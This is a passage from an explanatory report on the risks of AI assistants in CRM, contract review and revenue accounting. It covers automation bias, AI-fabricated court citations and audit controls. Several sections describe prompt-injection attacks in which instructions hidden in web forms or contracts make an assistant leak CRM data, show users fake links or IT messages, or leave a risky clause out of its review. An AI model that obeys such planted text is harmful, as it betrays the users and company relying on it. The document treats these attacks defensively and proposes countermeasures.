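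Customers have to rely on the vendor to block some of the ways data can leave. An administrator at the example company can remove email tools and web search from the assistant, but the data in ReLeak left through Microsoft's own services, and she would have had no practical way to know that a background service was opening links in new files.

Planted instructions can also trick employees into leaking data. PromptArmor warns in its account of Claude for Legal that such an instruction could make Claude show a lawyer a fake link or a false message from IT support. The lawyer may trust either one more than she would in a suspicious email. Removing links from the answer helps, but the assistant could still display a telephone number for the lawyer to call.

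For web leads, keeping private data away from the assistant may be easier than finding every way the data could leak. The example company could have an assistant sort new leads using only the submitted form and a public list of products. An attacker who took control of that assistant would get only his own message and some information from the company's website. If a seller wants to know whether the customer has written before, ordinary software can search the CRM and show her the answer without passing it through the assistant. ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed all depended on an agent that could both read a stranger's form and query other people's records.

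Filtering out suspicious text is a weaker defence. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that attackers can change the formatting, characters or language and keep the meaning, so a filter that looks for particular words is easy to evade. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. AI has also made attempts easier. Cato's researchers, for example, used AI agents to write and test the prompts for ReLeak. Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attackers, and searching existing leads for odd instructions may reveal earlier attempts.

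A more promising approach is to keep outsiders' text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first turns the user's request into a short program. Other software can then check the program's steps and the data flow between them against the user's goal. For a request to summarise a new lead, the program would read one record, summarise it and show the result to the seller. An instruction in the lead's text to send an email would fail because the program has no step that sends one. The approach needs tools with clear functions, such as "read this record", and doesn't work well for an agent that operates by clicking on a screen.

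Fixing the steps in advance protects the assistant's actions more than the text it writes. A model still has to read the lead's text to summarise it, and that text can distort the summary.

### A review that leaves out a clause

Instructions in a contract can corrupt its review even if every access limit works. Suppose a customer's draft has a clause on page 31 that removes the liability cap for data breaches, and an instruction elsewhere in the document causes the assistant to leave the clause out of its report. Under the authority table, only the general counsel and the finance director can approve uncapped liability, but neither hears about the clause. The contract is grouped with the 240 a month that look routine. The assistant has read only the files it needed, changed nothing and sent nothing outside the company, so an administrator who checked the logs would see a normal review.

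Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping data from people who shouldn't have it) from integrity, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define to include the correctness of a system's output. ForcedLeak was a failure of confidentiality, but the missing clause is a failure of integrity, and limiting what the assistant can read or change does very little to prevent it.

PromptArmor warns of this risk in Claude's contract reviews. The misleading text could be in the contract or in an accompanying document, which people tend to read less closely. Briefings have the same weakness, because an instruction in any one source could make the assistant omit or play down something important, or attribute it to the wrong person, "without triggering any security alarm".

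PromptArmor describes the risk but reports no test of it, so its account doesn't show how often a review would fail. The Agentforce and Copilot demonstrations make the risk plausible, because in each a model followed instructions in text it was only supposed to process. Misleading a contract review should also be easier in one respect, since the attacker doesn't need to get any data out.

Most customers would have good reasons not to hide instructions in a contract. Someone who fills in a web form can use a false name, but a customer puts its real name on a contract and usually hopes to work with the supplier for years. Hidden instructions would also look very bad in a later dispute. But honest companies routinely do something milder. A customer's cover letter may describe its liability terms as normal for the industry. An experienced lawyer will ignore that, but an assistant might take it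 as fact and mark an unusual clause as standard, even though nobody meant to attack the assistant.

A company can measure the problem in its own reviews. A lawyer selects contracts with known departures from the playbook, and a security tester adds text meant to influence the result to a copy of each. If the assistant reports a departure in the original but not in the altered copy, the added text has worked. The tester should include ordinary sales talk as well as deliberate attacks.

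Even a perfect score in the blind test on representative contracts is weak evidence that the assistant will catch a clause that a customer has deliberately worded to avoid detection. Many companies use the same few products, so such a customer could buy one and try different wordings until the clause no longer appeared in the report. Testing can therefore provide strong evidence of a problem, but it can't show that the assistant will resist texts the tester didn't think of.

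### Checks that don't depend on the assistant's account

The company can start by giving the assistant less of the text that the customer wrote to persuade. A review needs the contract and its amendments, but rarely the cover letter. The company can also convert each contract into page images and extract the text from those, so that the assistant reads roughly what a person would see. This removes hidden comments and invisible text, but not misleading text in plain view.

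Another option is to give the assistant one clause at a time, each in a fresh session, so that text on page 12 can't affect its reading of page 31. But this also hides text the assistant needs, such as a definition at the front that may change what the liability clause means. The company could run both kinds of review and have a lawyer look at any clause where the results differ.

When a customer returns a draft that the company has already reviewed, ordinary comparison software can list every difference between the two versions, including edits the customer made without tracking them. The software compares the text character by character and doesn't follow instructions, so nothing the customer writes can make it skip a change. This works equally well when the customer starts from the company's own standard contract. It can't help with a first draft written by the customer, because there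 is nothing to compare it with.

For those first drafts, the company can use fixed checks for the clauses it cares about. If the playbook has 25 positions, the company requires the assistant to return 25 entries, each giving the exact wording of the clause and its page number, or stating that the contract has no such clause. Ordinary software rejects any report with a missing entry and checks that each quotation appears in the contract. It also searches the contract for words such as "liability", "indemnify" and "unlimited", and flags any paragraph that contains one but appears in none of the entries. In the example, it would flag the clause on page 31 if the assistant had left it out.

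These checks catch omissions better than they catch clauses that the assistant plays down. If the report quotes the uncapped liability clause and calls it standard, the software won't flag it, but the lawyer will at least see the customer's exact words next to the company's position. A clause can also lack the search words. A promise to "make good any loss" may create as much liability as an indemnity without using either "liability" or "indemnify". The lawyers should add such phrases to the list as they find them, and keep the list away from customers.

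The remaining option is to have contracts read by a person who hasn't used the assistant. A lawyer who reads a random 24 of the 240 routine-looking contracts in full each month needs about 24 hours, at an hour each. A single manipulated contract has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If there are five in a month, the chance of finding at least one is about 41%. Such sampling will eventually reveal a repeated problem, but it will probably miss a single attack.

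So the company also needs a lawyer to read every contract above a certain value in full, even if the assistant labels it routine, because a mistake in one of these would cost more. The value must come from the CRM or the finance department, because a figure from the assistant's report could be wrong for the same reason as the rest of the report. As in the blind test, the lawyer reads the contract before opening the report.

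## How advice from a read-only assistant changes decisions

A lawyer who reads a contract before the assistant's report can form her own view of it. Most people at the example company will read the report first, because it is meant to save them time. A sales manager, for example, reads the assistant's summary of a deal before deciding on the discount. She can reject all of it, but the CRM's permission settings don't limit how much it influences her.

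Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem because the system didn't mention it. Manipulated documents can cause either mistake, but so can an honest summary of accurate records, since any summary leaves things out and puts the rest in some order.

### What the assistant flags and what it leaves out

Suppose a sales manager's team has 300 open deals, and she has time to review 12 a week. She asks the assistant which deals are likely to slip, and it flags 12. She makes every decision about those deals herself, but the assistant's selection has in effect determined which 288 she won't review that week. If one of them is a $400,000 deal that looks healthy only because the seller never wrote up a bad phone call, she probably won't find out in time to act.

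In contract work, an assistant's flags draw the lawyer's attention to the terms the playbook covers. The assistant might flag four departures from the playbook in a customer's draft, and the lawyer negotiates those four. The draft also lets the customer transfer the contract to any other business, including one of the company's competitors. The assistant doesn't flag this clause because the playbook has no position on transfers. A lawyer reading the draft from the beginning might well have questioned it.

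Omissions from a summary are harder to notice than a missing flag, because the summary seems complete. A 200-word brief drawn from forty call notes has to leave out most of what they contain. If it omits that the customer's main supporter of the purchase has changed jobs, the seller goes into the call expecting support from someone who has left. A contract summary might correctly report a three-year term but omit the customer's right to cancel on 30 days' notice, leading the finance director to count on three years of revenue.

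Courts see omissions like these too. Williams reports that a New York judge called the failure to cite controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

### The order of a list

People who are short of time start at the top of a list and stop when the time runs out. Suppose a sales manager has two hours to review deals. If the assistant sorts them by amount, she spends most of that time on large deals that her best sellers are already watching. If it sorts them by time since the last contact with the customer, she spends it on neglected deals, many of them small. Both lists are accurate, and she may not have asked for either order.

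A contract report usually lists departures from the company's standard terms in the order they appear in the document. Suppose the company could accept slower payment, which is covered on page 2, but needs the liability cap, which is covered on page 40. A lawyer who works down the list on a call with the customer argues about payment first, and by the time she reaches the cap, the customer may feel it has conceded enough.

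### The first number seen

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's estimate to stay close to the first number she sees, even if she has reason to think that number is wrong. Suppose a sales manager would have forecast $3.5 million for the quarter from her own knowledge of the deals, but she first reads the assistant's report, which gives $4.2 million. She thinks that is too high and reduces it to $4 million. She feels she has corrected it firmly, but her forecast is still half a million dollars higher than it would have been without the report.

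For a lawyer, the number might be a liability cap. If the assistant suggests a cap of 18 months' fees for the $85,000-a-year customer, the lawyer may open the negotiation at $127,500 instead of the $85,000 she would otherwise have offered.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how well 1,339 teachers in Greece corrected a wrong grade. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list that marked its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was three points too low in the harsh version, where the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and three points too high in the lenient version, where the student had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the suggested grade came from a colleague and the others that it came from an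 AI system. The teachers then gave their own grades.

When teachers thought the harsh suggestion came from a colleague, their grades were an average of about 1.4 points from the fair grade, compared with about 1.6 points when they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%. Errors were larger with the lenient suggestion, at about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, but the difference between the labels was not statistically significant.

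The label made a modest difference, and only in one direction. More surprisingly, all four groups stayed far from a grade they could work out by counting the correct answers. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points off, so on average the teachers removed about half of the error in the harsh version and little more than a third in the lenient one. This fits anchoring, but the experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so part of the remaining error may just reflect how these teachers grade.

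In a contract review, a harsh mistake would be flagging an acceptable clause, and a lenient one would be marking a risky clause as standard. If lawyers behave like the teachers, they will keep some needless objections because an AI raised them, which wastes time and annoys customers. They would also often leave lenient mistakes uncorrected, whether the first reviewer was an AI or a colleague, and these could cost the company far more. Grading an exercise is very different from negotiating a contract, though, so the effect could be considerably larger or smaller.

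Being comfortable with technology didn't seem to stop teachers from deferring more to a harsh grade when it came from an AI. The effect appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who rated their technical skills highly. Goulas and colleagues found no clear effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree or those less confident with technology, but they warn that the differences between groups are uncertain. The teachers also rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one, so a company's staff may not fully correct an AI's numbers even if they are sceptical of it.

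### Ready-made wording

Accepting a suggestion takes one click, while writing an alternative may take ten minutes. For example, a seller asks the assistant for a follow-up email and gets a draft that includes a promise to give the customer a working system "by the end of March". She might not have named a date herself, but the draft reads well, so she sends it.

An assistant's suggestion can narrow the options a lawyer considers. For example, it might suggest changing the company's duty in a contract from "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts". The lawyer compares the two phrases, prefers the second and accepts the edit. If she had worked from the customer's draft alone, she might have deleted the duty altogether.

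Ambrogi reports Microsoft figures showing that more than 1,800 users of its early-access legal tool generated nearly 100,000 AI edits between April and October 2026. They kept roughly seven in ten, or nearly 40 per user. This is good evidence that the tool influences what contracts contain, though users also rejected about 30,000 edits.

But the figure doesn't show whether the edits were correct. Suppose 80 of every 100 suggested edits are right. A careful lawyer might keep 68 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones, while a lawyer who barely reads them might keep 56 right ones and 14 wrong ones. Both keep 70 edits, but the second lawyer puts seven times as many mistakes into the contract.

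Microsoft's internal ratings don't measure whether the suggested edits were correct either. The company reported more than 90% for fluency, more than 95% for conciseness and more than 85% for relevance, but a redline can meet all three criteria and still set the liability cap at the wrong amount. Microsoft released no results from an independent legal benchmark. The acceptance rate also leaves out edits the tool should have suggested but didn't.

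### What reviewers do when the assistant is wrong

To measure how people handle wrong suggestions, researchers need to know the right answers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had these answers for default judgment cases, in which the court can rule for the claimant because the defendant hasn't responded. The claimants were companies that buy unpaid debts, and California requires them to prove certain facts, such as the date of the last payment. Trained research assistants had checked every case at least three times, and the majority view counted as correct.

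The reviewer checks a case file, which averages about 55 pages, against seven fixed requirements, much as a lawyer reviewing a contract checks the draft against a playbook.

The researchers recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training and had each review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students, chosen at random, worked without AI. Others saw an AI recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each point, with a short explanation and quotations linked to the original page.

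Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. In absolute terms, accuracy rose from about 88% to about 94%, which cut the number of errors by nearly half, and each requirement took about 13 seconds less.

The published rates also allow a rough estimate of which errors disappeared. Each group made 1,428 judgments (seven requirements in each of 204 case reviews), and 89 of the requirements had real defects.

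| Students' errors | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected a requirement that was in order | about 144 | about 76 |
| Missed a real defect | about 22 of 89 | about 14 of 89 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students with the assistant found eight more defects, and six of those concerned a single requirement, that the claimant must not ask for more than its original claim allowed. For proof of who owned the debt, each group missed three of the six defects. With so few defects, one or two cases can change these comparisons a lot.

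The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so roughly 100 of its 1,428 recommendations were wrong. The students caught most of these mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students working alone had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues call this over-reliance. It affected only a few cases for each requirement but appeared across the requirements, and they conclude that it is hard to remove completely. The benefit from correct recommendations outweighed this loss.

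The students don't seem to have treated the assistant as infallible. With its help, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although the difference was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose by only about two points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

These results are encouraging for contract review, with some reservations. Students could easily catch wrong recommendations because the design let them click on a quotation and see the page it came from. The largest improvements came where the answer was a fact buried in the file. For example, errors about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%. A lawyer looking for a liability cap has much the same task. But when a sales manager reads that a deal has a 70% chance of closing by December, no page contains the answer. She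 can check the call notes behind the estimate, but she can't check the estimate itself until December.

The students also used the assistant for only one session, right after training. Worledge and colleagues warn that over weeks and months, people may come to rely on it too much or too little, and they plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a consultancy's report which warns that lawyers, particularly junior ones, are already coming to treat AI as an authority. The report draws on interviews with 16 law firm leaders, so it records their impressions and doesn't measure how often lawyers defer to AI.

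No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure what contract reviewers or sales forecasters do when an assistant gives them a wrong answer. In the closest study that Worledge and colleagues cite, four software lawyers used a specialised model to check the licences of datasets. They saved substantial time, but the study didn't quantify any change in accuracy. Worledge and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the complaint cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

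Edelman's *Impact of M365 Copilot on Legal Work at Microsoft* describes an experiment in Microsoft's own legal department, in which volunteers carried out three realistic legal tasks and some of them, chosen at random, were given Copilot. A comparison like this can show whether Copilot helps overall. To learn how much it misleads people, the researchers would also have to record what the volunteers did each time Copilot was wrong.

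### Signing without checking

People may not check an AI's work even when they have to sign for the result. Court filings are a good test because lawyers who sign false ones can lose money, cases and their reputations. Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that the filing has a proper legal basis. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) describes an October 2026 ruling that lawyers must therefore read the cases they cite, which would confirm that the cases exist. The lawyer in that case had used AI to find cases and cited them without checking, and one was invented. The judge found a violation but imposed no penalty.

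The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 1,398 cases in early May 2026, and Williams gives the latest count as more than 2,293. The United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

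People representing themselves, rather than lawyers, account for 60% of the US cases, though they have to sign their filings too. The database includes only filings in which a court noticed invented material, so it doesn't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain any. AI use in filings is now common. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 18% of the text as AI-generated in 2026, up from about 1% in 2023. Most people who use AI for filings may check their work properly.

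Individual cases show how people can sign work without checking it. In a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). He may well have thought he had been thorough. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay nearly $40,000 in fees and costs.

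The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who asked Claude to correct invented quotations that a law clerk had found in his first draft. He believed the output was accurate and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations in it that were false or misrepresented. The lawyer was fined $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course.

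Sometimes the person whose name is on a document has hardly seen it. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a lawyer who let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which a local lawyer told the court he had received a brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its false citations. The judge fined two other lawyers on the case and spared him. A sales director who signs whatever she is given at the end of the quarter is in much the same position.

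Mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed in contracts than in court filings. Anyone can look up a citation in a legal database, and both the judge and the opposing lawyer have reasons to do so. But only the company's own staff can check a clause against its playbook. The customer may notice that the company has accepted an unusually generous liability cap but has no reason to complain. The company may learn of the mistake only when the customer makes a claim, perhaps years later.

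### When a score counts as the decision

European law has had to settle when advice counts as the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company could try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

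The EU Court of Justice considered this question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information, while lenders made the decisions.

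On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court also saw a gap in people's protection, because the lender that made the formal decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it made no decision.

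The ruling didn't ban credit scores. The regulation allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The Court left it to the German court to examine whether German law authorised this kind of scoring.

Most of the example company's deals fall outside the ruling because the regulation protects individuals. A customer that is a limited company can't invoke Article 22, however closely the sales manager follows the assistant's advice on its discount. Article 22 could apply if the customer is a sole trader, or if the company asks a director to guarantee payment personally and relies on a score to judge whether she can. The regulation also protects the company's own staff. If the assistant scores the 40 sellers on their pipelines and the head of sales relies heavily on those scores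 to choose whom to dismiss, the company could face the same question as SCHUFA.

A company can also ask the Court's question where no law requires it. Suppose a sales manager grants exactly the discount that the assistant suggests in 98 out of 100 requests. She may be judging each request independently and reaching the same figure, or she may be approving the assistant's figure without judging the request. The company can't tell which from her rate of agreement, just as Microsoft's acceptance rate can't show whether the edits were right. To find out, it would need an approval step that records her own decision before she sees the suggestion.

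### People also make mistakes without an assistant

People also make mistakes when they decide without an assistant. Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had already granted a default judgment. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases because of major defects, reduced the amount in 10%, and made the claimant correct its papers first in 32%. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had major defects, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements in the audit. The court's lawyers had an average of four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

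Even the students who worked alone did better than that, probably because they had a checklist and more time. A company should likewise compare assisted review with the review it actually gets, which may come from a tired lawyer reading her ninth contract of the day. Assisted review will often be better by that comparison. If the students' rates applied to the 60 contracts a month with an unusual term, and each had only one, lawyers working alone would miss about 15 of those terms and lawyers with the assistant about 9. The real rates could be quite different, but an assistant would have to mislead people far more often than this one did to make review worse overall.

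The case is weaker for forecasts. A manager can't check a forecast against a document, and the Stanford results depended on students being able to do that. Managers can also lose the benefit of making independent estimates. If four sales managers each estimate the quarter from their own knowledge, some will probably be too high and others too low, so part of the error cancels out when the estimates are combined. If all four start from the same $4.2 million and adjust it slightly, their errors will tend to go in the same direction.

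The benefit in contract review also depends on how the company uses the time the assistant saves. The students had up to ten minutes per case with or without the assistant, so using it did not reduce the time available for checking. If the 26% saving held for the example company's 300 one-hour reviews, its lawyers would gain about 78 hours a month. If the company filled those hours with more contracts, the extra pressure might undo some of the improvement. If the lawyers instead spent them on the 60 contracts with unusual terms, each of those contracts would get more than an hour of extra attention.

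## How a suggestion becomes an official record or figure

When a seller accepts a suggested deal stage, it influences people who never saw the suggestion. They see a CRM entry under a colleague's name, or a forecast total, and have little reason to ask where it came from. Contract terms that an assistant extracts can enter the company's accounts in much the same way.

### Ten deals move up a stage

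Suppose a seller at the example company emails ten customers an invitation to a product presentation and mentions it in her call notes. None of the customers has replied. Each deal is worth $200,000 and is at the "qualified to buy" stage, which HubSpot weights at 40% by default. The assistant reads the notes and suggests moving all ten deals to "presentation scheduled", which has a 60% weight. The seller is in a hurry and did send the invitations, so she agrees.

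Each deal's weighted amount rises from $80,000 to $120,000, so the weighted pipeline gains $400,000, although no customer has done anything. The sales manager may decide these deals need less attention, and the finance director may approve a new hire.

The company's forecasting assistant probably won't catch the mistake, because it doesn't read the call notes that would show nobody has replied. It might even treat ten deals advancing on the same day as a sign of strong demand and raise its estimate further, which would count the unanswered emails twice.

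| Step | What the next person or program sees | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant suggests a stage | The stage, the reason and the call note | Nothing yet |
| The seller accepts it | The stage, her name and the date | The reason, and the assistant's part in it |
| The forecast adds up the deals | A total for each stage | Who moved which deal |
| The manager reads the forecast | A $400,000 increase since last week | Any hint that no customer acted |

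Most of the information about where the suggestion came from is lost at the second step. An audit log like HubSpot's shows the assistant's part only when the assistant makes the edit itself. The example company's assistant can't write to the CRM, so the seller reads the suggestion in a chat window and changes the stage by hand, and the CRM records an ordinary edit. Removing write access therefore makes it harder to tell later which changes the assistant prompted.

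Sellers entered optimistic deal stages long before they had AI. An experienced manager learns which sellers do this and discounts their deals. This correction stops working when the stages reflect the assistant's judgement instead of the seller's. An assistant that misreads one seller's invitations will probably misread everyone's.

### OpenAI's contract data agent

Sales forecasts are mostly for internal use, but data from signed contracts helps determine the revenue a company reports. OpenAI (2025) reported that its finance staff used to read each contract line by line and retype its start date, billing terms and renewal clauses into a spreadsheet. In less than six months, the volume grew from hundreds of contracts a month to more than a thousand, while the team hired one person.

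OpenAI's finance and engineering staff built an agent that extracts data from contracts, which can be PDFs, scans or phone photos with handwritten edits. The agent retrieves the relevant passages and turns them into structured data, such as a table with a column for the start date. Finance staff then review the data, along with the agent's explanation of any non-standard terms and references to the supporting material. They confirm how the company should classify the revenue, and the results go into a data warehouse, a database that staff can search and analyse.

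The agent works overnight, and OpenAI reports that it halved review time. In a May update, OpenAI (2026) said its finance team was using Codex, its coding agent, to process five times as many contracts with the same number of people. Neither account gives an error rate. If 1% of a thousand contracts a month were still wrong after review, ten wrong entries would reach the warehouse each month.

As in a playbook review, an unusual term that the agent classifies as standard will probably get little attention. An analyst who later adds up a column in the data warehouse may see neither the agent's explanation nor the contract.

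Poor scans are a likely source of mistakes like this. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal team that used AI to find clauses allowing a party to end a supplier contract without giving a reason. The tool was highly accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes, so the team began sending doubtful faxes to a person. Through regular monitoring, the team later found that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse again. The case is an illustration without figures, but a company that accepts phone photos should measure accuracy on them separately.

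### What the revenue classification decides

ASC 606 is the US accounting standard for revenue from contracts with customers. It determines how much revenue a company records and when, which can differ from when the customer pays. The accountant has to work out what the company promised, what it expects to be paid, and when it has kept each promise.

Small differences in wording can change when a seller records revenue. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* distinguishes two promises that a seller of AI software might make. If the seller promises to keep the software available throughout the contract, it typically records revenue evenly over time. If it promises a set number of successful results, such as resolved customer complaints, it typically records revenue as it delivers them.

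Suppose a customer pays a fixed $120,000 for a year that starts on 1 October, and the software resolves 6,000 complaints by 31 December. If the company promised to keep the software available for the year, it records a quarter of the fee, $30,000, by 31 December. If it promised to resolve 12,000 complaints, it has delivered half of them and records $60,000. An assistant that mistakes the first promise for the second would overstate revenue for the year ending 31 December by $30,000. The same mistake across 40 contracts with the same terms and usage would overstate it by $1.2 million.

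Either way, the total and the cash received over the life of the contract are both $120,000. But investors compare one year with another, and a company that finds a large error after publishing its accounts may have to correct them. Its chief executive and chief financial officer will also have certified the wrong figures.

Other classifications change the amount of revenue as well as its timing. A company that resells another firm's software for $100,000 and keeps $15,000 reports $100,000 of revenue if the standard treats it as the seller, but only $15,000 if it just arranges the sale. OpenAI lists this question in a job advertisement for a senior revenue accountant, along with what the company has promised customers and how to treat payments that vary. The job includes evaluating "complex and ambiguous transactions", so OpenAI still seems to want specialists for its hardest contracts.

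### What auditors expect of the data

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of checks a company uses to keep significant errors out of its published accounts. The finance reviewer's confirmation can be one of them. If she works from a table that an assistant produced, her check depends on the table being accurate and complete. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US auditors of public companies, explained in an alert that the effectiveness of a control depends partly on the controls over the accuracy and completeness of any system-generated data it uses.

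The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for these auditors. Under *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses information produced by the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. This part of the standard doesn't mention AI, but a table of contract terms extracted by an assistant would presumably count as such information.

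Accuracy and completeness need different checks. If the company signed 300 contracts and the table has 294 rows, a reviewer can compare every row with its contract, find no mistakes, and still miss six contracts. The reviewer can find them by taking the signature service's list of completed contracts and looking for each one in the table. A single row can also be incomplete if the assistant never saw an amendment to that contract.

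*AS 1105* also treats an original document as more reliable evidence than a scan or other electronic conversion, whose reliability depends on the controls over converting and storing it. For electronic information that a company received from outside, such as a purchase order emailed by a customer, a newer paragraph requires the auditor to find out where it came from and how the company processed it. The auditor must then test either whether the company modified the information or the controls over its handling. This requirement applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). This part of the audit will be difficult if the company keeps only the assistant's table and can't produce the file it received.

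Companies and auditors had trouble with such data before they used generative AI. RSM's *PCAOB staff spotlight on auditor use of data and reports* (2024) lists inadequate testing of controls over the data a reviewer uses as a common deficiency in the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles.

The PCAOB has not written separate rules for AI. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, reports that older standards still largely govern these tools, though in 2026 the PCAOB asked for public comments on how to update them. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has taken a similar position. Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* quotes an SEC deputy chief accountant who said in June that detailed rules would be hard to write because the technology was changing so quickly. In a December statement on the subject, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that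 management is responsible for the financial statements and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology supplier, according to Para's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026).

The most detailed guidance comes from COSO, a group of five accounting and auditing associations whose internal control framework is widely used by US public companies. COSO commissioned the paper by Emett and colleagues, which advises companies to treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence. Under the paper's working definition, a company relies on AI for a financial control if a manager approves an accounting entry using only the AI's output, but not if she repeats the work herself, on every item or a sample, and documents it.

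By this definition, a finance reviewer who reads the agent's explanation and clicks "confirm" is relying on the agent, even though a person has approved every contract. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear how often its reviewers open the contract itself. Emett and colleagues say that a company relying on AI this way should keep a record of the prompt, the settings and the model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions.

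Assistants used outside the finance department can also become part of the accounting process. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs advises auditors to establish early how far a company relies on AI, either directly in its accounting or indirectly through other business functions. If the example company's lawyers use an assistant to list contract terms and the finance department copies that list, the accounting relies on the assistant, perhaps without anyone in finance knowing.

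### Keeping the origin with the record

The company can start by storing each suggestion in its own field, so that it doesn't overwrite the stage that the forecast uses. Salesforce's pipeline agent has something similar. Gong and colleagues explain that their team stores AI-generated actions in a shared structure instead of writing them directly to CRM fields, and attaches reasons and citations that lead to specific lines in emails and transcripts. The example company's record for one of the ten deals might look like this:

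| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Stage used in the forecast | Qualified as a buyer (40%) |
| Suggested stage | Presentation scheduled (60%) |
| Origin of the suggestion | Assistant, with the date and model version |
| Source | Seller's call note: "invited to presentation" |
| Customer's own words | None found |
| Seller's decision | Not yet made |

The empty entry for the customer's own words should make the seller hesitate. If she accepts the suggestion anyway, the record should keep it, along with its origin and source. The sales manager can then compare the weighted pipeline with and without recent changes that began as suggestions, and would see that those changes account for the whole $400,000.

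A read-only assistant cannot write to this field, so either ordinary software has to save the suggestions there, or the seller has to choose "suggested by assistant" from a list when she changes a stage. Saving them automatically is better because sellers will sometimes forget. The label also has to be included when somebody exports the deals to a spreadsheet, because many forecasts are made there.

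An origin label becomes less useful as more records carry it. If the assistant proposes 90% of stage changes, a manager will soon stop noticing the label. She would learn more from a second label showing whether anyone had checked the suggestion against its source. Other programs can also use the labels. The forecasting assistant's query, for example, could leave out stage changes that nobody has checked, so that its forecasts don't rely on another assistant's guesses.

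The source link should open the most direct record of what the customer said or agreed to. Assistants now write many call notes, so the call note linked to a suggested stage may itself be an AI summary. A customer's email or a call recording is better evidence. For a contract, the link should open the clause in the signed version, and somebody still has to check that the document is current. In another example from Emett and colleagues, a cash forecast went wrong because the AI used payment terms from an outdated customer contract.

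Finally, the company should regularly compare a sample of its records with their sources. Suppose a finance employee picks 60 of 300 signed contracts at random, whether or not the assistant flagged them, and compares the table with the signed text. If all 60 match, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 300 are wrong. She should also check the largest contracts, but keep those results separate from the random sample. *AS 1105* doesn't allow auditors to project results from specially selected items to the rest, and the same reasoning applies to contracts the assistant flagged.

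FEI (2026), an association of finance executives, also suggests comparing the AI's output with an independent model's. This could reduce the manual work, but two models that read the same blurred scan may make the same mistake, and neither can find a contract that nobody uploaded.

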